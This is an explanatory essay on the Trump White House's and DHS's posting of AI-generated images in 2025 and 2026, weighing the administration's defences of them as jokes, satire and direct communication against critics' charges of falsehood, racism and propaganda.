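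Government Technology called the entry on Google's Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly the first concrete evidence that DHS used AI generators for material it shares with the public. At the time of the disclosure, more than 140 current and former Google employees and more than 30 from Adobe had been pressing the companies to take a stand against ICE.

The DHS entry is probably an answer to a standard question, and its estimate of 100 to 1,000 licences is probably a standard range, so the true number could be near either end. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a small agency that decides workplace safety disputes, filled in a form with a line nearly identical to the one in the DHS entry: "Editing images, videos, or other public affairs materials using AI." The form, in OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), gives Firefly and Instagram's Edits as examples and has a field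 for estimated "licenses/users". The commission entered Microsoft 365 apps and a range of 1 to 100. The question also concerns editing, so an office that used Firefly only to tidy the background of a photograph could give the same answer as one that generated whole films.

DHS's access to Flow, Google's film-assembly program, makes it more likely that the department generated some of its videos with AI, and Flow could produce something like the Santa video. But Government Technology reported that outsiders cannot verify which company's tool made a given item, or whether AI was involved at all. Adobe lets users attach a disclosure to videos made with its tools, but uploading the file to another site sometimes removes it.

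The inventory also does not cover the White House. Information about the software its account uses comes from reporting such as The Daily Beast's story on the arrest cartoon.

### Official posts after the first year

DHS published an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the 3 April deadline, according to FedScoop (2026). The update mainly concerned how the department manages the risks of "high-impact" uses, a category meant for systems that affect people's rights or safety. Making publicity pictures is unlikely to count as high-impact, so this kind of oversight probably does not cover the posts.

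The posts continued in March 2026, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promoted his "Eat Real Food" campaign with a video in which a shirtless, AI-generated version of him wrestles a man dressed as a Twinkie snack cake. The Daily Beast's *RFK Jr. Ripped for ‘Childish’ AI Wrestle Video* collected the mockery that followed. Unlike most of the immigration posts, the video demeans nobody, and its message is ordinary dietary advice.

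In 2026, the White House account posted a video of a flying saucer lifting someone over a border wall, with a link to ALIENS.GOV, a government website that attacked immigrants. AI use is only suspected; Raw Story wrote in *'Unbelievably barbaric': Internet cringes at White House's anti-immigrant post* that the video "seems" AI-generated.

In September 2026 DHS had to withdraw an image it had posted as part of a campaign against unlicensed commercial drivers. The image showed a bearded man in a head covering facing Optimus Prime, the robot hero of the *Transformers* films, who wore DHS insignia. In the text, DHS urged "Mr. Singh" to get off "our roads" and leave the country. Entertainment Weekly and an AFP report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *US DHS Ad Targeting ‘Mr Singh’ Sparks Racism, Profiling Row* (2026), both called the imagery AI-generated. Millions of Sikhs are named Singh, and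 Sikh and Indian-American groups called the post racist.

DHS deleted the picture on 10 September. The department then said that the man in it was Harjinder Singh, a truck driver accused of causing a crash in Florida that killed three people in August 2025. It dismissed the criticism as "nonsensical drivel" and did not explain the deletion, according to Open Magazine's *Who is 'Mr Singh'?* (2026). The department's account is hard to reconcile with the picture, which gave no first name and did not mention the crash, so a driver named Singh who saw it would have had no reason to think it was about someone else.

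### What changes when a government account posts an image

It is easier to establish who is responsible for posting an image than who made it. Trump said of the pope picture on the White House account that somebody had done it "in fun". Whoever posted it had access to a government account run by salaried officials. An aide may have copied the picture from a supporter, but publishing it was part of the aide's job.

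The public also pays for the work, though probably not much. Making an image with ChatGPT takes minutes, and even 1,000 software licences are a trivial expense for a department the size of DHS. Staff time probably costs more than the software. The stronger objection is to the purpose of the spending, and federal law limits what agencies may spend on publicity.

The account's grey check mark helps people establish whether the White House posted a picture, but it does not verify the picture itself. In November 2026 a picture circulated, supposedly from the White House, of Trump in the red coat of an eighteenth-century British soldier with the slogan "Patriots in Control". Lead Stories' *NO Evidence White House Posted Image Showing Trump As A British Redcoat* (2026) found no evidence that the White House had posted it and concluded that it was AI-generated. The attribution was believable because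 official accounts had spent nearly two years posting pictures of Trump in roles such as a king, a pope and a Jedi.

The most serious difference is that some of the people depicted are being arrested, prosecuted or deported by the government. Warren, a senator, can reply to a picture of herself in front of a large audience, while the woman in the March 2025 cartoon was being held by the same administration that mocked her. Axios similarly contrasted the White House's memes, which targeted a vulnerable group, with those of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, which played on the candidate's own quirks.

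The woman in the cartoon had been convicted, according to Pfeiffer, but Harjinder Singh had only been accused when DHS said that its picture was of him. A government department that depicts a defendant as a film villain's counterpart may make it harder to find open-minded jurors. The picture could also affect people with no connection to the case. *The Post Came Down. The Message Didn't* (The Steady State and Shora, 2026) describes the murder of Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh killed in Arizona four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by a gunman who mistook him for an Arab Muslim. A few years later, DHS's own civil rights office produced posters to explain Sikh articles of faith to the public. Kareem Shora, who worked on that effort, gave their first principle as "show RESPECT" and "do no harm".

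## The administration's defence: jokes, satire and direct communication

White House spokespeople and their allies have mostly defended the use of AI-generated imagery in general, usually with a sentence or two in reply to a reporter. The spokespeople have rarely defended a particular image at length. Together, the remarks make a coherent case, and parts of it are strong.

### What officials and allies have said

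In some remarks, officials defended Trump's posts as direct and open communication. In October 2025 Liz Huston, an assistant press secretary, told the New York Times that no leader had used social media to reach Americans directly "more creatively and effectively". Kush Desai, another spokesman, called Trump "the most memetic communicator in presidential history" in a statement to NBC News. When a reporter asked about the medbed video, Leavitt, then the press secretary, replied that Trump was "incredibly transparent". She said that he liked to share memes and that it was "quite refreshing" to have a president who was so open.

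Other remarks defend the images as humour. Asked about Catholics who disliked the picture of him as pope, Trump said "They can't take a joke?" and later added, "Have to have a little fun, don't you?" Vance said of the sombrero videos that "the president's joking, and we're having a good time", according to The Hill's *Vance defends AI-generated Trump videos targeting Jeffries*. He thought it possible to negotiate in good faith while making fun of the other side. The best-known statement of this kind came from Mike Johnson, the House speaker, who told reporters on 20 October 2025, two days after the fighter-jet video, that Trump "is using satire to make a point" and was "not calling for the murder of his political opponents" (Axios, *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation*, 2025).

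The White House account joined in on 11 July 2025, posting "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes" with a photograph of a sign on the White House lawn that mocked shocked critics. ("Banger" is slang for excellent.) On 20 July it posted "The memes will continue", a slogan from Kaelan Dorr, the communications official. Dorr had answered anger about the cartoon of the weeping woman whom ICE had arrested with "the arrests will continue. The memes will continue", as The Guardian Nigeria's *Meme politics* reported. The slogan echoes an old joke about a notice telling staff that the beatings will continue until morale improves. During the government shutdown, a spokesperson promised that the "sombreros will continue" until the Democrats gave in. Dorr used the slogan again in January 2026 for the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest.

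No official has set all this out as a single argument, but it would be roughly this. Most of the images are plainly fictional, so they mislead nobody. Caricature is an old and legally protected part of politics. A president who posts directly is more open than one who speaks through the press. Rivals post similar material. If all of that is right, critics are really objecting to Trump's taste or politics, not to deception or misuse of his office.

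### Is the fiction obvious?

The portraits of Trump are usually obvious fictions, such as the one showing him as a Jedi. Rodriguez-Feo Vileira, writing for the Associated Press, described them as "not deceptive but self-evident in their fictitiousness". Fantastical pictures of Trump were the largest group in the New York Times review, with at least 21 of the 62 posts.

The claim is weaker for the attacks on opponents, of which the newspaper counted at least 14. On 8 September 2025, Trump's account posted a video that faked the voice of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the House. The fake Pelosi swears repeatedly and complains that since leaving Congress she can no longer get inside information for her share trading. NBC News described this as a false admission of a crime, and Tuquero called the underlying allegation unproven. Pelosi was still in Congress at the time, so a well-informed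 viewer could tell that the video was a spoof, but this was harder for someone who did not follow politics closely.

Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praises the White House's social media team, accepts that some people will not see the joke. He told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that people who are always online recognise a meme instantly, while their grandparents may not, but will ask about it because it looks real. Henry saw this as an advantage. A defender could add that a misunderstanding does little harm if a grandchild soon clears it up. That may be right, but it depends on how many people ask, and it doesn't show that nobody is misled.

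Henry Ajder, an AI consultant, made an objection that applies even if everyone spots the fake. He told Rodriguez-Feo Vileira that people share clearly fake content because it seems to reveal what someone is really like. They know the event never happened but still take the picture as "their truth about what the world is like". The obvious reply is that all caricature works this way. A cartoonist who draws a politician as a pig expects readers to conclude something about the politician, and nobody considers the drawing a lie.

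The reply is good, but it moves the argument from the picture to the message. If a caricature makes a claim about the world, people can ask whether the claim is true. Calling the sombrero video a joke explains the sombrero but does not justify the false claim about health care that came with it. White House staff are also reluctant to say that the memes are only jokes. "We're effectively communicating a message," Dorr told The Hill, and the account's digital director, Billy McLaughlin, wrote on leaving that the work was "not entertainment for entertainment's sake", according to The Daily Beast. It is reasonable to take them at their word and judge the memes by what they communicate.

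### Is it satire?

Cartoonists have long caricatured American politicians. Rodriguez-Feo Vileira cites Thomas Nast, whose cartoons in the 1870s showed William "Boss" Tweed, a corrupt New York politician, swollen with greed. Tweed supposedly demanded an end to "those damned pictures". Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, told AFP in a report carried by Black Belt News Network that today's edited images could be considered the contemporary version of newspaper cartoons. He added that there was "a notable lack of decorum" when they came through official government channels.

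Scheirer's reservation is only partly about manners. Nast was a private citizen drawing a man who ran a city. The law protects such cartoonists because powerful people can punish them, and the White House does not need that protection. The joke about "banger memes" is correct that the Constitution does not forbid them, but that proves little. The Constitution does not forbid a president to be rude to citizens either, and few people would call that a reason to be rude.

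The fighter-jet video is the hardest case for this defence because its targets were protesters. Nearly seven million people across all 50 states took part in the "No Kings" demonstrations that day, according to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025). The organisers described the events as lawful and peaceful. Mediaite's *Mike Johnson Lauds Trump's Use of 'Satire'* notes that one of the people under the falling excrement is Harry Sisson, a left-wing influencer who holds no office.

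Johnson did not explain what point the video made, as The Independent's *Johnson defends AI video of Trump dropping feces on No Kings protesters* noted. It could be read as satire in the ordinary sense. The protesters said that Trump behaved like a king, so the video gives him a crown and exaggerates the accusation until it looks silly. This reading explains the crown better than the excrement, which only expresses contempt for the people below. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, also seems to have taken the video as an expression of contempt, since his own post, with a laughing emoji, celebrated Trump defecating on "these No Kings losers". The comedian Jon Stewart rejected Johnson's description of the video as satire and said that it offended him professionally (Mediaite's *‘I’m Offended as a Comedian!’*).

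Defenders can say that it is fair for a president to joke about his critics because mockery has always gone in both directions. Nast himself sometimes drew on behalf of those in power, as in 1872, when he savaged Horace Greeley, who was running against the sitting president, Ulysses Grant. The protesters had also spent the day mocking Trump, and defenders can argue that it would be odd if he alone could not mock them back.

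Still, a protester who draws Trump as a baby cannot have him arrested, whereas Trump directs the agencies that police demonstrations, investigate organisations and deport people. The people he mocks therefore have reason to wonder whether the government will act against them. His audience is also far larger than that of almost anyone he mocks. These differences matter much less when the target is a party leader like Jeffries than when it is an influencer or a woman in custody. Satire by a president can be legitimate, but the tradition of mocking the powerful does little to justify it when the target is not powerful.

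### Is posting directly more open?

Leavitt's argument has some merit. Many people may review a press release before it is published, and it often obscures what a president thinks. Trump's late-night posts show what amuses and angers him. In 2026, Vance similarly told Fox News that one of the good things about Trump was that he "is not filtered".

Trump often disowns what his account has posted, which complicates the defence that he is communicating directly. When he denied any part in the pope picture, he said he had "no idea where it came from", according to The Washington Times (2025), and that he first saw it on Sunday evening. His account had posted it on Friday night, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump says Catholics 'loved' fake AI image of him as pope* (2025). If he was right, the picture was on his account for two days before he saw it, and during that time his followers were not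 hearing directly from the president.

The official explanation of the video showing the Obamas as apes changed twice in less than a day. Leavitt first defended the clip as part of an "internet meme" with Trump as king of the jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*, and told critics to "please stop the fake outrage". The White House then blamed a staff member. That evening Trump said he had passed the video to "the people" who post for him, Good Morning America reported. He said "I didn't make a mistake" and refused to apologise. Michigan Public's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026) noted that the clip contained none of the longer video Leavitt had described. Tim Scott, a Black Republican senator and an ally of Trump, called it "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House".

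As defenders can point out, Trump takes questions about his posts more readily than most presidents would. But the public learned who was responsible for them, so far as it did, only because reporters asked. The White House has not been open about its own staff either, and The Daily Beast described the identity of its meme-makers as one of its "most closely guarded secrets". Trump's posts show his moods and enthusiasms, but much less about who made an image, who chose it and whether he had looked at it, which citizens would need to know to hold anyone responsible.

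### Do rivals do the same?

Democrats have used some of the same tactics. Hours after Johnson's remarks about satire, Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, posted an AI-generated video of excrement falling on Johnson's head and also called it "satire" (The Independent, *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson’s head*). The Democratic National Committee, once known for careful talking points, now posts insults and memes of Vance with a swollen face, and in May 2025 it made a sexual insinuation about a White House official without evidence (NOTUS). Governor Gavin Newsom's press office, which is also an official channel, posts imitations of Trump.

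These examples help the defence only in a narrow way, since they don't justify the practice and several were replies to Trump. A Democrat who enjoyed Moskowitz's video can't consistently object to AI-generated insults as such, and has to explain why Trump's are worse. The most likely answers are that he holds more power, or that a particular post was false or racist. These are better objections because they would apply equally to a drawing.

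### Which posts the defence fits

The defence works best for absurd pictures that demean nobody, such as Trump pole vaulting or playing football with Ronaldo. It also works fairly well for the picture of Elizabeth Warren as Eva Perón, which mocks a senator over a policy dispute about Argentina, as a newspaper cartoon could.

The picture of Trump as pope deceived hardly anyone, but his claim that "the Catholics loved it" was wrong as a general statement. The New York State Catholic Conference told him that there was "nothing clever or funny about this image" so soon after Pope Francis's funeral, Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported. Other commentators took it as a joke, Scanlon reported in *Trump dismisses criticism of AI image showing him as pope*. Defending the picture as a joke does not answer the people it hurt, since even an obvious joke can hurt people.

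In April 2026 the administration gave conflicting defences of another religious picture. Trump's account posted an image of him in biblical robes, healing a sick man with light coming from his hands, and deleted it the next day. Trump said he had thought "it was me as a doctor" (Weissert, Boak and Winfield, *Trump refuses to apologize to the Pope*, 2026). Vance said the same day that Trump "was posting a joke" and removed it because people did not understand his humour (National Catholic Register, *Vance Says Trump Was ‘Posting a Joke’ With Now-Deleted Jesus-Like Image*). These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if Trump thought the picture showed him as a doctor, he was not joking about being Jesus. One adviser told Axios that "everyone thought it was a joke" (*Scoop*, 2026). In a national poll of 2,560 adults later that month, 87% reacted negatively to the post, including 80% of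 those who had voted for Trump in 2024 (Axios, *Poll*, 2026). The poll did not measure whether anyone was misled.

Calling a post a joke or satire is a weak defence when the material is realistic. The medbed video promised every American a "medbed card" for new hospitals, and a sick person who believed it could have put off treatment. Leavitt defended Trump's right to post the video rather than calling it a joke. She said "it's his social media", according to Mediaite's *Karoline Leavitt Defends Trump’s Now-Deleted Post About Magic Cure-All ‘Med Beds’*.

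David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the altered arrest photograph a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as another humorous post and so shield the White House from criticism. In October 2026, Trump's account posted what appears to be an AI-edited photograph of a restored White House column, according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). That picture was supposed to show finished building work and contained no joke.

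## The critics' case: official falsehood and demeaning images

Some of Trump's critics say the images spread false stories, some say they demean people, and some say they resemble the propaganda of authoritarian states. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a picture can be racist without making a factual claim, and a flattering portrait of Trump can follow an authoritarian pattern without insulting anyone.

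### False stories in memorable form

Katherine Ognyanova, who studies communication at Rutgers University, accepts that earlier presidents distorted reality, but she told Tuquero that there was no precedent for the "regular dissemination of deepfakes from the Oval Office". Tuquero complained that the posts reduce complicated issues to crude talking points "regardless of factual basis". The researcher Alice Marwick made a similar argument about the American right in general in an essay summarised in Raw Story's *'Right-wing fantasy'* (2026), saying that generative AI lets it "bring its inflammatory rhetoric to life".

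The health care claim in the sombrero video is a good example. Federal law already barred immigrants in the country illegally from Medicaid and subsidised insurance, and the Democrats had not proposed lifting that ban. Anyone could have checked this in a few minutes, but the 19,400 people who reshared the video were probably not looking for information about health policy. Ognyanova also pointed out that such posts are hard to answer. They "make a splash", and if anyone objects, Trump can call them a joke instead of defending the accusation.

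Nora Benavidez, a lawyer at the advocacy group Free Press, went further, telling Chopra that AI was "the perfect tool to capture attention and distort reality" and calling the video of Barack Obama's arrest a lie. Taken literally, that is doubtful, because liars want to be believed and few viewers were likely to think the arrest was real. But the video also implies that Obama belongs in prison, and Trump was accusing him of serious crimes in earnest at the time. That implication is harder to rebut than the arrest itself, because the scene doesn't specify a crime that a fact-checker could investigate.

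This charge applies to only a minority of the posts. Most of the posts Tuquero counted promoted Trump or his administration, and a picture of him as Superman contains no claim that anyone could check. Ognyanova's warning that deepfakes "can look indistinguishable from reality" applies to even fewer, mainly the medbed clip.

### The video of the Obamas as apes

Critics say the images demean people even when they deceive no one. They called several of the first-year images racist, including the sombrero video and the trailer about Somali immigrants. Until February 2026, most Republicans defended such posts or kept quiet.

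Shortly before midnight on 5 February, in the first week of Black History Month, Trump's account posted a 62-second video. *Donald Trump DID Post A Video Including A Clip Portraying The Obamas* (Thompson, 2026) traced it to a website called PatriotNewsOutlet.com. The first 60 seconds promote a debunked claim about voting machines in the 2020 election. In the last two seconds, the song "The Lion Sleeps Tonight" begins and the smiling faces of Barack and Michelle Obama appear on the bodies of apes.

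The ending seems to come from "President Trump: King of the Jungle", a longer AI-generated video that circulated on X in October 2025, according to KTVU's *Trump deletes racist video of Obamas as apes in Truth Social post*. The Daily Beast identified its maker as Xerias, who apparently also made the video of Trump bombarding protesters from a fighter jet. Xerias reacted to Trump's February post with "LMAO My President".

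Barrow and Boak (2026), in *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash*, explained that the comparison with apes is so offensive because it goes back to eighteenth-century pseudo-science that people used to justify slavery. T-shirts also showed Obama as a monkey when he was a candidate and president. Trump's post included only the Obamas, although the longer video also shows Joe Biden, who is white, as an ape eating a banana. A defender could cite Biden's inclusion to say that Xerias was mocking a party and not a race, but the insult has a history for the Obamas that it does not have for Biden. Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., responded that Black Americans "are beloved of God" and "are not apes".

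The White House first responded on the Friday morning with Leavitt's *Lion King* defence. Barrow and Boak noted that the film is set on the savannah and has no great apes. The post was gone by noon, about 12 hours after it appeared, and the White House was blaming a staff member. That evening Trump said he had seen only the beginning of the clip and also blamed his staff. "Generally, they look at the whole thing. But I guess somebody didn't," he said, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump says 'I didn't see whole thing' after racist post*. Asked whether he condemned the clip, he said "Of course I do", but he would not apologise.

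The video's ending may have been an accident. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, said the video appeared to be a screen recording that continued past the voting-machine material and automatically scrolled to the next clip. Straight Arrow News' *Obama condemns video Trump posted showing him, Michelle Obama as apes*, which compared left- and right-leaning coverage, found that right-leaning outlets stressed this explanation. It is plausible because the two parts are unrelated and the second breaks off almost at once. It would also be consistent with Trump's account of what he saw.

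But an accident cannot explain Leavitt's statement, because she knew what the clip showed when she defended it. *Trump removes racist video of Obamas after backlash* (Fatimah and Sexton, 2026) quotes Kamala Harris, who made this point when she called the later explanation a "cover-up". The evidence that anyone at the White House meant to post the ape imagery is weak, but there is good evidence that its official position for several hours was that nothing was wrong with it.

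Several Republicans thought a lack of intent did not excuse the post. Mike Lawler, a congressman from New York, called it "incredibly offensive — whether intentional or a mistake" and asked for an apology. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi called it "totally unacceptable" and also wanted Trump to apologise. Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, blamed a "toxic and racist climate within the White House", regardless of who had posted it. Obama responded about a week later, in an interview reported in OPB's *Obama responds to Trump sharing racist AI video* (2026). He described a "clown show" on social media and television and said that people who once felt bound by decorum no longer seemed ashamed.

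### A glorified leader and an enemy

Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research methods, compared Trump's feed with the state media of authoritarian regimes, calling it "the Russian playbook with an American accent". In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, he said that such media repeatedly glorify the leader as "strong, calm, historic" and construct an enemy, who may be a criminal, a threat or "something less than human".

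Tuquero's figures fit this description, since 33 of the 36 posts either promoted Trump and his administration or degraded his opponents. But election advertisements would probably produce similar figures, because most praise one candidate or attack another. The comparison has to rest on how the posts praise and attack.

Van Ess has a good case on the attacks. In July 2025, a post on Trump's account showed Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs. Less than two months later, the account posted an instruction to the attorney general to prosecute three of Trump's enemies, including Schiff. Candidates often call their opponents crooks, but Trump, unlike most candidates, had authority over the prosecutors.

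The most extreme case of glorification is the picture of Trump as a Christ-like healer, which his account posted on 12 April 2026, Orthodox Easter. He had just attacked Pope Leo XIV, a critic of the war with Iran, as "WEAK on Crime". In the picture, Trump wears a white robe and a red cloak. He holds a glowing orb in one hand and rests the other on the forehead of a man in what looks like a hospital bed. A nurse, a soldier and a praying woman look on, beneath eagles and an American flag.

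Some of Trump's religious allies, who had seldom criticised him, were appalled. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump post appearing to depict him as Jesus removed amid backlash* (2026) quoted several of them. Megan Basham, a conservative Protestant writer, called the picture "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy" and said Trump should ask the American people and God for forgiveness. Isabel Brown, a Catholic podcaster, called it "disgusting and unacceptable". Michael Knowles, another Catholic podcaster, thought Trump should delete it "no matter the intent". The post came down late on Monday morning, after more than 12 hours. Trump told reporters, "I did post it". He said he had seen a doctor in the picture and connected the doctor with the Red Cross, but nothing in the picture refers to that organisation.

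As with many of the account's images, someone else had published this one first. Axios' *Trump discussed "Jesus" meme with Bill Pulte before posting it, sources say* (2026) reports that the pro-Trump influencer Nick Adams posted the original on X in February with a caption that said Trump was "healing this nation". Two advisers said that Bill Pulte, the government's housing finance chief, brought it to Trump's attention, although a third denied that Pulte had supplied it. By April the picture had gained a horned figure in the sky, which some viewers took for a demon.

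Adams's caption turns the picture into a political metaphor, and many supporters had described Trump in similar terms without causing a scandal. An administration official told the Inquirer that this time was different because Trump had cast himself in the role, which was "sacrilegious at best", while at rallies his supporters had done it for him.

The outcome also counts against van Ess's comparison. Trump's critics, including those in conservative media, could object publicly, and both the healer picture and the ape video disappeared within a day. Trump does not control the media around the images, though the images themselves may resemble authoritarian propaganda. Russian state television does not broadcast religious allies of Russia's president calling him a blasphemer, and he does not withdraw his portrait because they object.

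Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, said the images aggrandise Trump and denigrate those he opposes, calling them "an extension of his verbal rhetoric". Her claim is narrower and easier to defend because it does not depend on a foreign model and anyone can check it against his speeches.

### Are the images slopaganda?

Many critics now call all of this "slopaganda." Klincewicz and colleagues coined the word in 2025, in the philosophy journal *Filosofiska Notiser*, for AI slop spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argued that it differs from older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed. Scale is how much a propagandist can produce. Scope is the range of audiences they can address with tailored messages, because AI can write a different version for each town or even each reader. Speed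 is how fast the material travels through social networks.

Klincewicz and colleagues also pointed to a psychological mechanism, the illusory truth effect. In experiments going back to 1977, people who encountered a statement repeatedly judged it more likely to be true, whether or not it was. A propagandist can use AI to produce many variations of the same story, so readers may encounter it more often. The researchers said more work was needed to establish how repetition combines with other things that persuade people.

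Their main example was News Corp Australia, which was using AI to produce 3,000 "local" news stories a week. They said that Trump's false Taylor Swift endorsement from August 2024 did not count, because it was a one-off and depended on Trump's very large audience, not on a mass of supposedly informative items aimed at particular groups.

By that standard, the first-year images do not qualify either. Trump's account posted about one a week, and every follower saw the same feed. Most of the images, such as Trump as a king or a Jedi, were not presented as information. The 2026 output comes closer in scale, but 57 AI posts in the first three weeks of May is still only 19 a week. The images spread quickly mainly because Trump is famous and reporters cover him.

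Repetition is easier to find. NPR counted 71 posts by Trump about the 2020 election in the first four months of 2026, all promoting the false claim that Biden stole it. But the Financial Times found only 18 AI posts on any subject in those months. On these figures, at least 53 of the 71 posts repeated the claim without identifiable AI imagery.

Near its end, the same paper uses the term less strictly than it defines it, describing Trump and Elon Musk as prominent in spreading "slopaganda and related forms of misinformation". In April 2026 two of its authors, Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz, wrote an article for The Conversation, which Asia Times republished. They now defined propaganda as communication intended to manipulate emotions, attention and memory as well as beliefs, and they listed Trump's fighter-jet video as slopaganda. They did not think the video deceived anyone; they thought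 its purpose was to express feelings and create associations.

In slides for a 2026 talk by Klincewicz and colleagues, "scope" now means the size of the audience instead of the tailoring of messages. Trump's enormous audience was a reason to exclude him in 2025, but the new wording makes it a reason to include him.

Journalists and commentators have used the word still more freely. New Lines Magazine called Trump the "slopagandist in chief". The Freethinker applied the term to a single picture, the White House's imitation of a Time cover with Trump in a crown. *The Ethics of Slopaganda* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses it for the use of AI to generate propaganda in general.

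Both the press and the people who proposed the 2025 definition have stretched it. The broader usage is reasonable, and "AI propaganda" describes many of the posts well enough. But the original argument was about mass-produced, personalised messages, so it does not apply to Trump's posts, which are neither.

### Reach, and what AI adds

Critics may overrate the influence of the images. NPR cited polling from around the 2024 election in which only 6% of people used Truth Social for news at least once a week, compared with 30% for X, and added that most Americans never see most of Trump's posts. During the Iran war, 404 Media argued that the White House's memes were ten years out of date and aimed only at people who already liked Trump, while Iran aimed its AI-generated Lego videos at the wider American public. Klincewicz, who helped coin the term "slopaganda", discussed on a KQED programme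 why the United States was losing the "meme war".

There is also a history of false alarms. After the 2016 election, many people feared that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had swayed voters with advertisements matched to their personalities. Klincewicz and colleagues call that panic "ultimately unjustified", although they worry that better tools could make the danger real and that small effects may decide close elections.

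A critic can reply that propaganda does not need to win over the general public. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that Truth Social is "where you get your marching orders if you're MAGA". Klincewicz and colleagues similarly distinguish between the ideologues who direct a movement, the officials who authorise its actions and the foot soldiers who carry them out. They argue that the officials don't have to be persuaded and only need something plausible to point to. This is a theory about propaganda in general, and applying it to Trump's images would require evidence that the images affected what particular officials or supporters did.

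The charge that the images demean people does not depend on whether the images influence anyone. The video of the Obamas would have been degrading even if it had not changed any votes.

Another reply is that much of this material would offend people even if it had been made without AI. The comparison of Black people with apes is centuries old, and someone with ordinary editing software could have put two faces on two cartoon bodies. Trump also called Somali immigrants "garbage", which involved no AI. The account posted a video suggesting, without evidence, that Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, was involved in the killing of a state legislator, Melissa Hortman, and NPR did not describe it as AI-made. A "made with AI" label would not have made the Obama video less racist, or the healer picture less blasphemous to those who found it so.

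AI matters more to the charge of falsehood. Before AI tools, a supporter working alone would have struggled to make a convincing fake Fox News report about medbeds, with Trump and his daughter-in-law both speaking. AI also lets people like Xerias and Adams supply Trump with far more pictures than a cartoonist could draw, so he and his staff have more to choose from and more that they may not check.

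## The view that the images are campaigning and a bid for attention

A third view is that Trump's account posts AI-generated images for much the same reason candidates run advertisements. Joshua Tucker, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, put this most clearly in AFP's *'AI president': Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals*. He thought Trump sees his time in office as "a non-stop political campaign". He saw the images more as "campaigning through trolling", or deliberate provocation, than as an attempt to convince people the scenes were real. But he also said that in many ways it would be better for a president to stay above the fray.

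An advertisement can be funny and still have a purpose, and it can work on people who know its scenes are staged. So the images could be effective campaign material even if hardly anyone believed them. Political scientists call the broader practice of campaigning while in office the "permanent campaign". *Distracting from the Epstein files?* (Peterson, 2025) describes this as the idea that governing and campaigning have merged, so presidents must constantly seek public approval.

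Other presidents have done this too. Boak (2026) recalled in *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* that Joe Biden's White House adopted a meme of him with lasers for eyes, which made him look vigorous while people were asking about his age. The historian Evan Cornog told the Associated Press that a candidate once needed real military service to campaign as a war hero, while a president can now generate a picture of himself as one. But campaign images could mislead before AI too. William Henry Harrison won the 1840 election with log cabins and hard cider as his symbols, although he came from a rich Virginia family.

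### Why a campaign might want to offend people

Adrian Shahbaz of Freedom House, an organisation that studies democracy around the world, told The New York Times that the appeal of controversial posts is that both people who enjoy them and people who are outraged by them share them. "That's twice the shares," he said. His figure is rough, since the two groups may not be the same size, but there is some evidence that the images reach people who dislike them.

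In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they had seen three of the AI-generated videos. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they had seen each one: 50% versus 30% for the fighter-jet video, 26% versus 13% for "Trump Gaza", and 21% versus 14% for the arrest of Barack Obama. If the videos had circulated mainly among Trump's admirers, Republicans should have been more likely to see them. But anger may not explain the videos' spread, because Democrats may have followed critical news about Trump more closely.

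Henry Ajder, the AI consultant, told The New York Times that posts like these were becoming "an international, new form of political messaging". He described them as clearly fake, absurd and designed to go viral, but said they often carried a message. While Trump was suggesting that Canada become the 51st state, one of his images showed him on a mountain beside a Canadian flag, and viewers could understand what he wanted without believing the scene was real.

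Some posts were about controversies that were already popular. When conservatives were angry with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel for planning to drop an older white man from its logo, Trump's account posted a video of Trump shaking hands with the man from the logo. Cayce Myers of Virginia Tech told Schneid and Chow that AI-generated video helps Trump set the national agenda and reach younger voters. The claim about younger voters is doubtful, because a September 2025 YouGov poll found that people of different ages saw Trump's posts at fairly similar rates, though the poll covered all his posts, not only those with AI imagery.

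### How far the images travel

Truth Social users reshared the video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero 19,400 times and the "FAFO" picture of Trump in a fedora 14,600 times, according to Tuquero. These were the account's two most reshared AI posts of the term up to late October 2025. The picture of Trump with a Nobel medal got more than 6,000 reposts and 31,000 likes.

A reshare shows that someone thought a post was worth passing on, but not how many people saw it, whether they believed it or whether it changed their minds. These numbers also don't show that AI made the posts more popular, since that would require a comparison with similar posts made without it. The record of 19,400 reshares equals only about 0.15% of the 12.6 million followers Trump had the following May.

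Reshares on Truth Social are a poor test of Shahbaz's argument in particular. Peterson notes that the network's regular news readers are overwhelmingly Republican, so most of the people who might share a post in anger are on other platforms. Reshare counts therefore mainly reflect supporters' enthusiasm.

The YouGov poll is a better measure of how many people a post can reach. Within four days of the fighter-jet video, 36% of Americans said they had seen it, and at least 15% more had heard about it. That is about half the country, although only 22% followed Trump on any social network. Far fewer people said they had seen the other two videos, which were months old by then.

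News coverage probably accounts for much of the difference. A study summarised by PsyPost found that Trump's engagement on Truth Social during the 2022 midterms generated more news coverage than his activity on Twitter did during the 2016 primaries. But Trump was also more newsworthy in 2022 because he was a former president, and AI-generated images were not yet a regular part of his feed.

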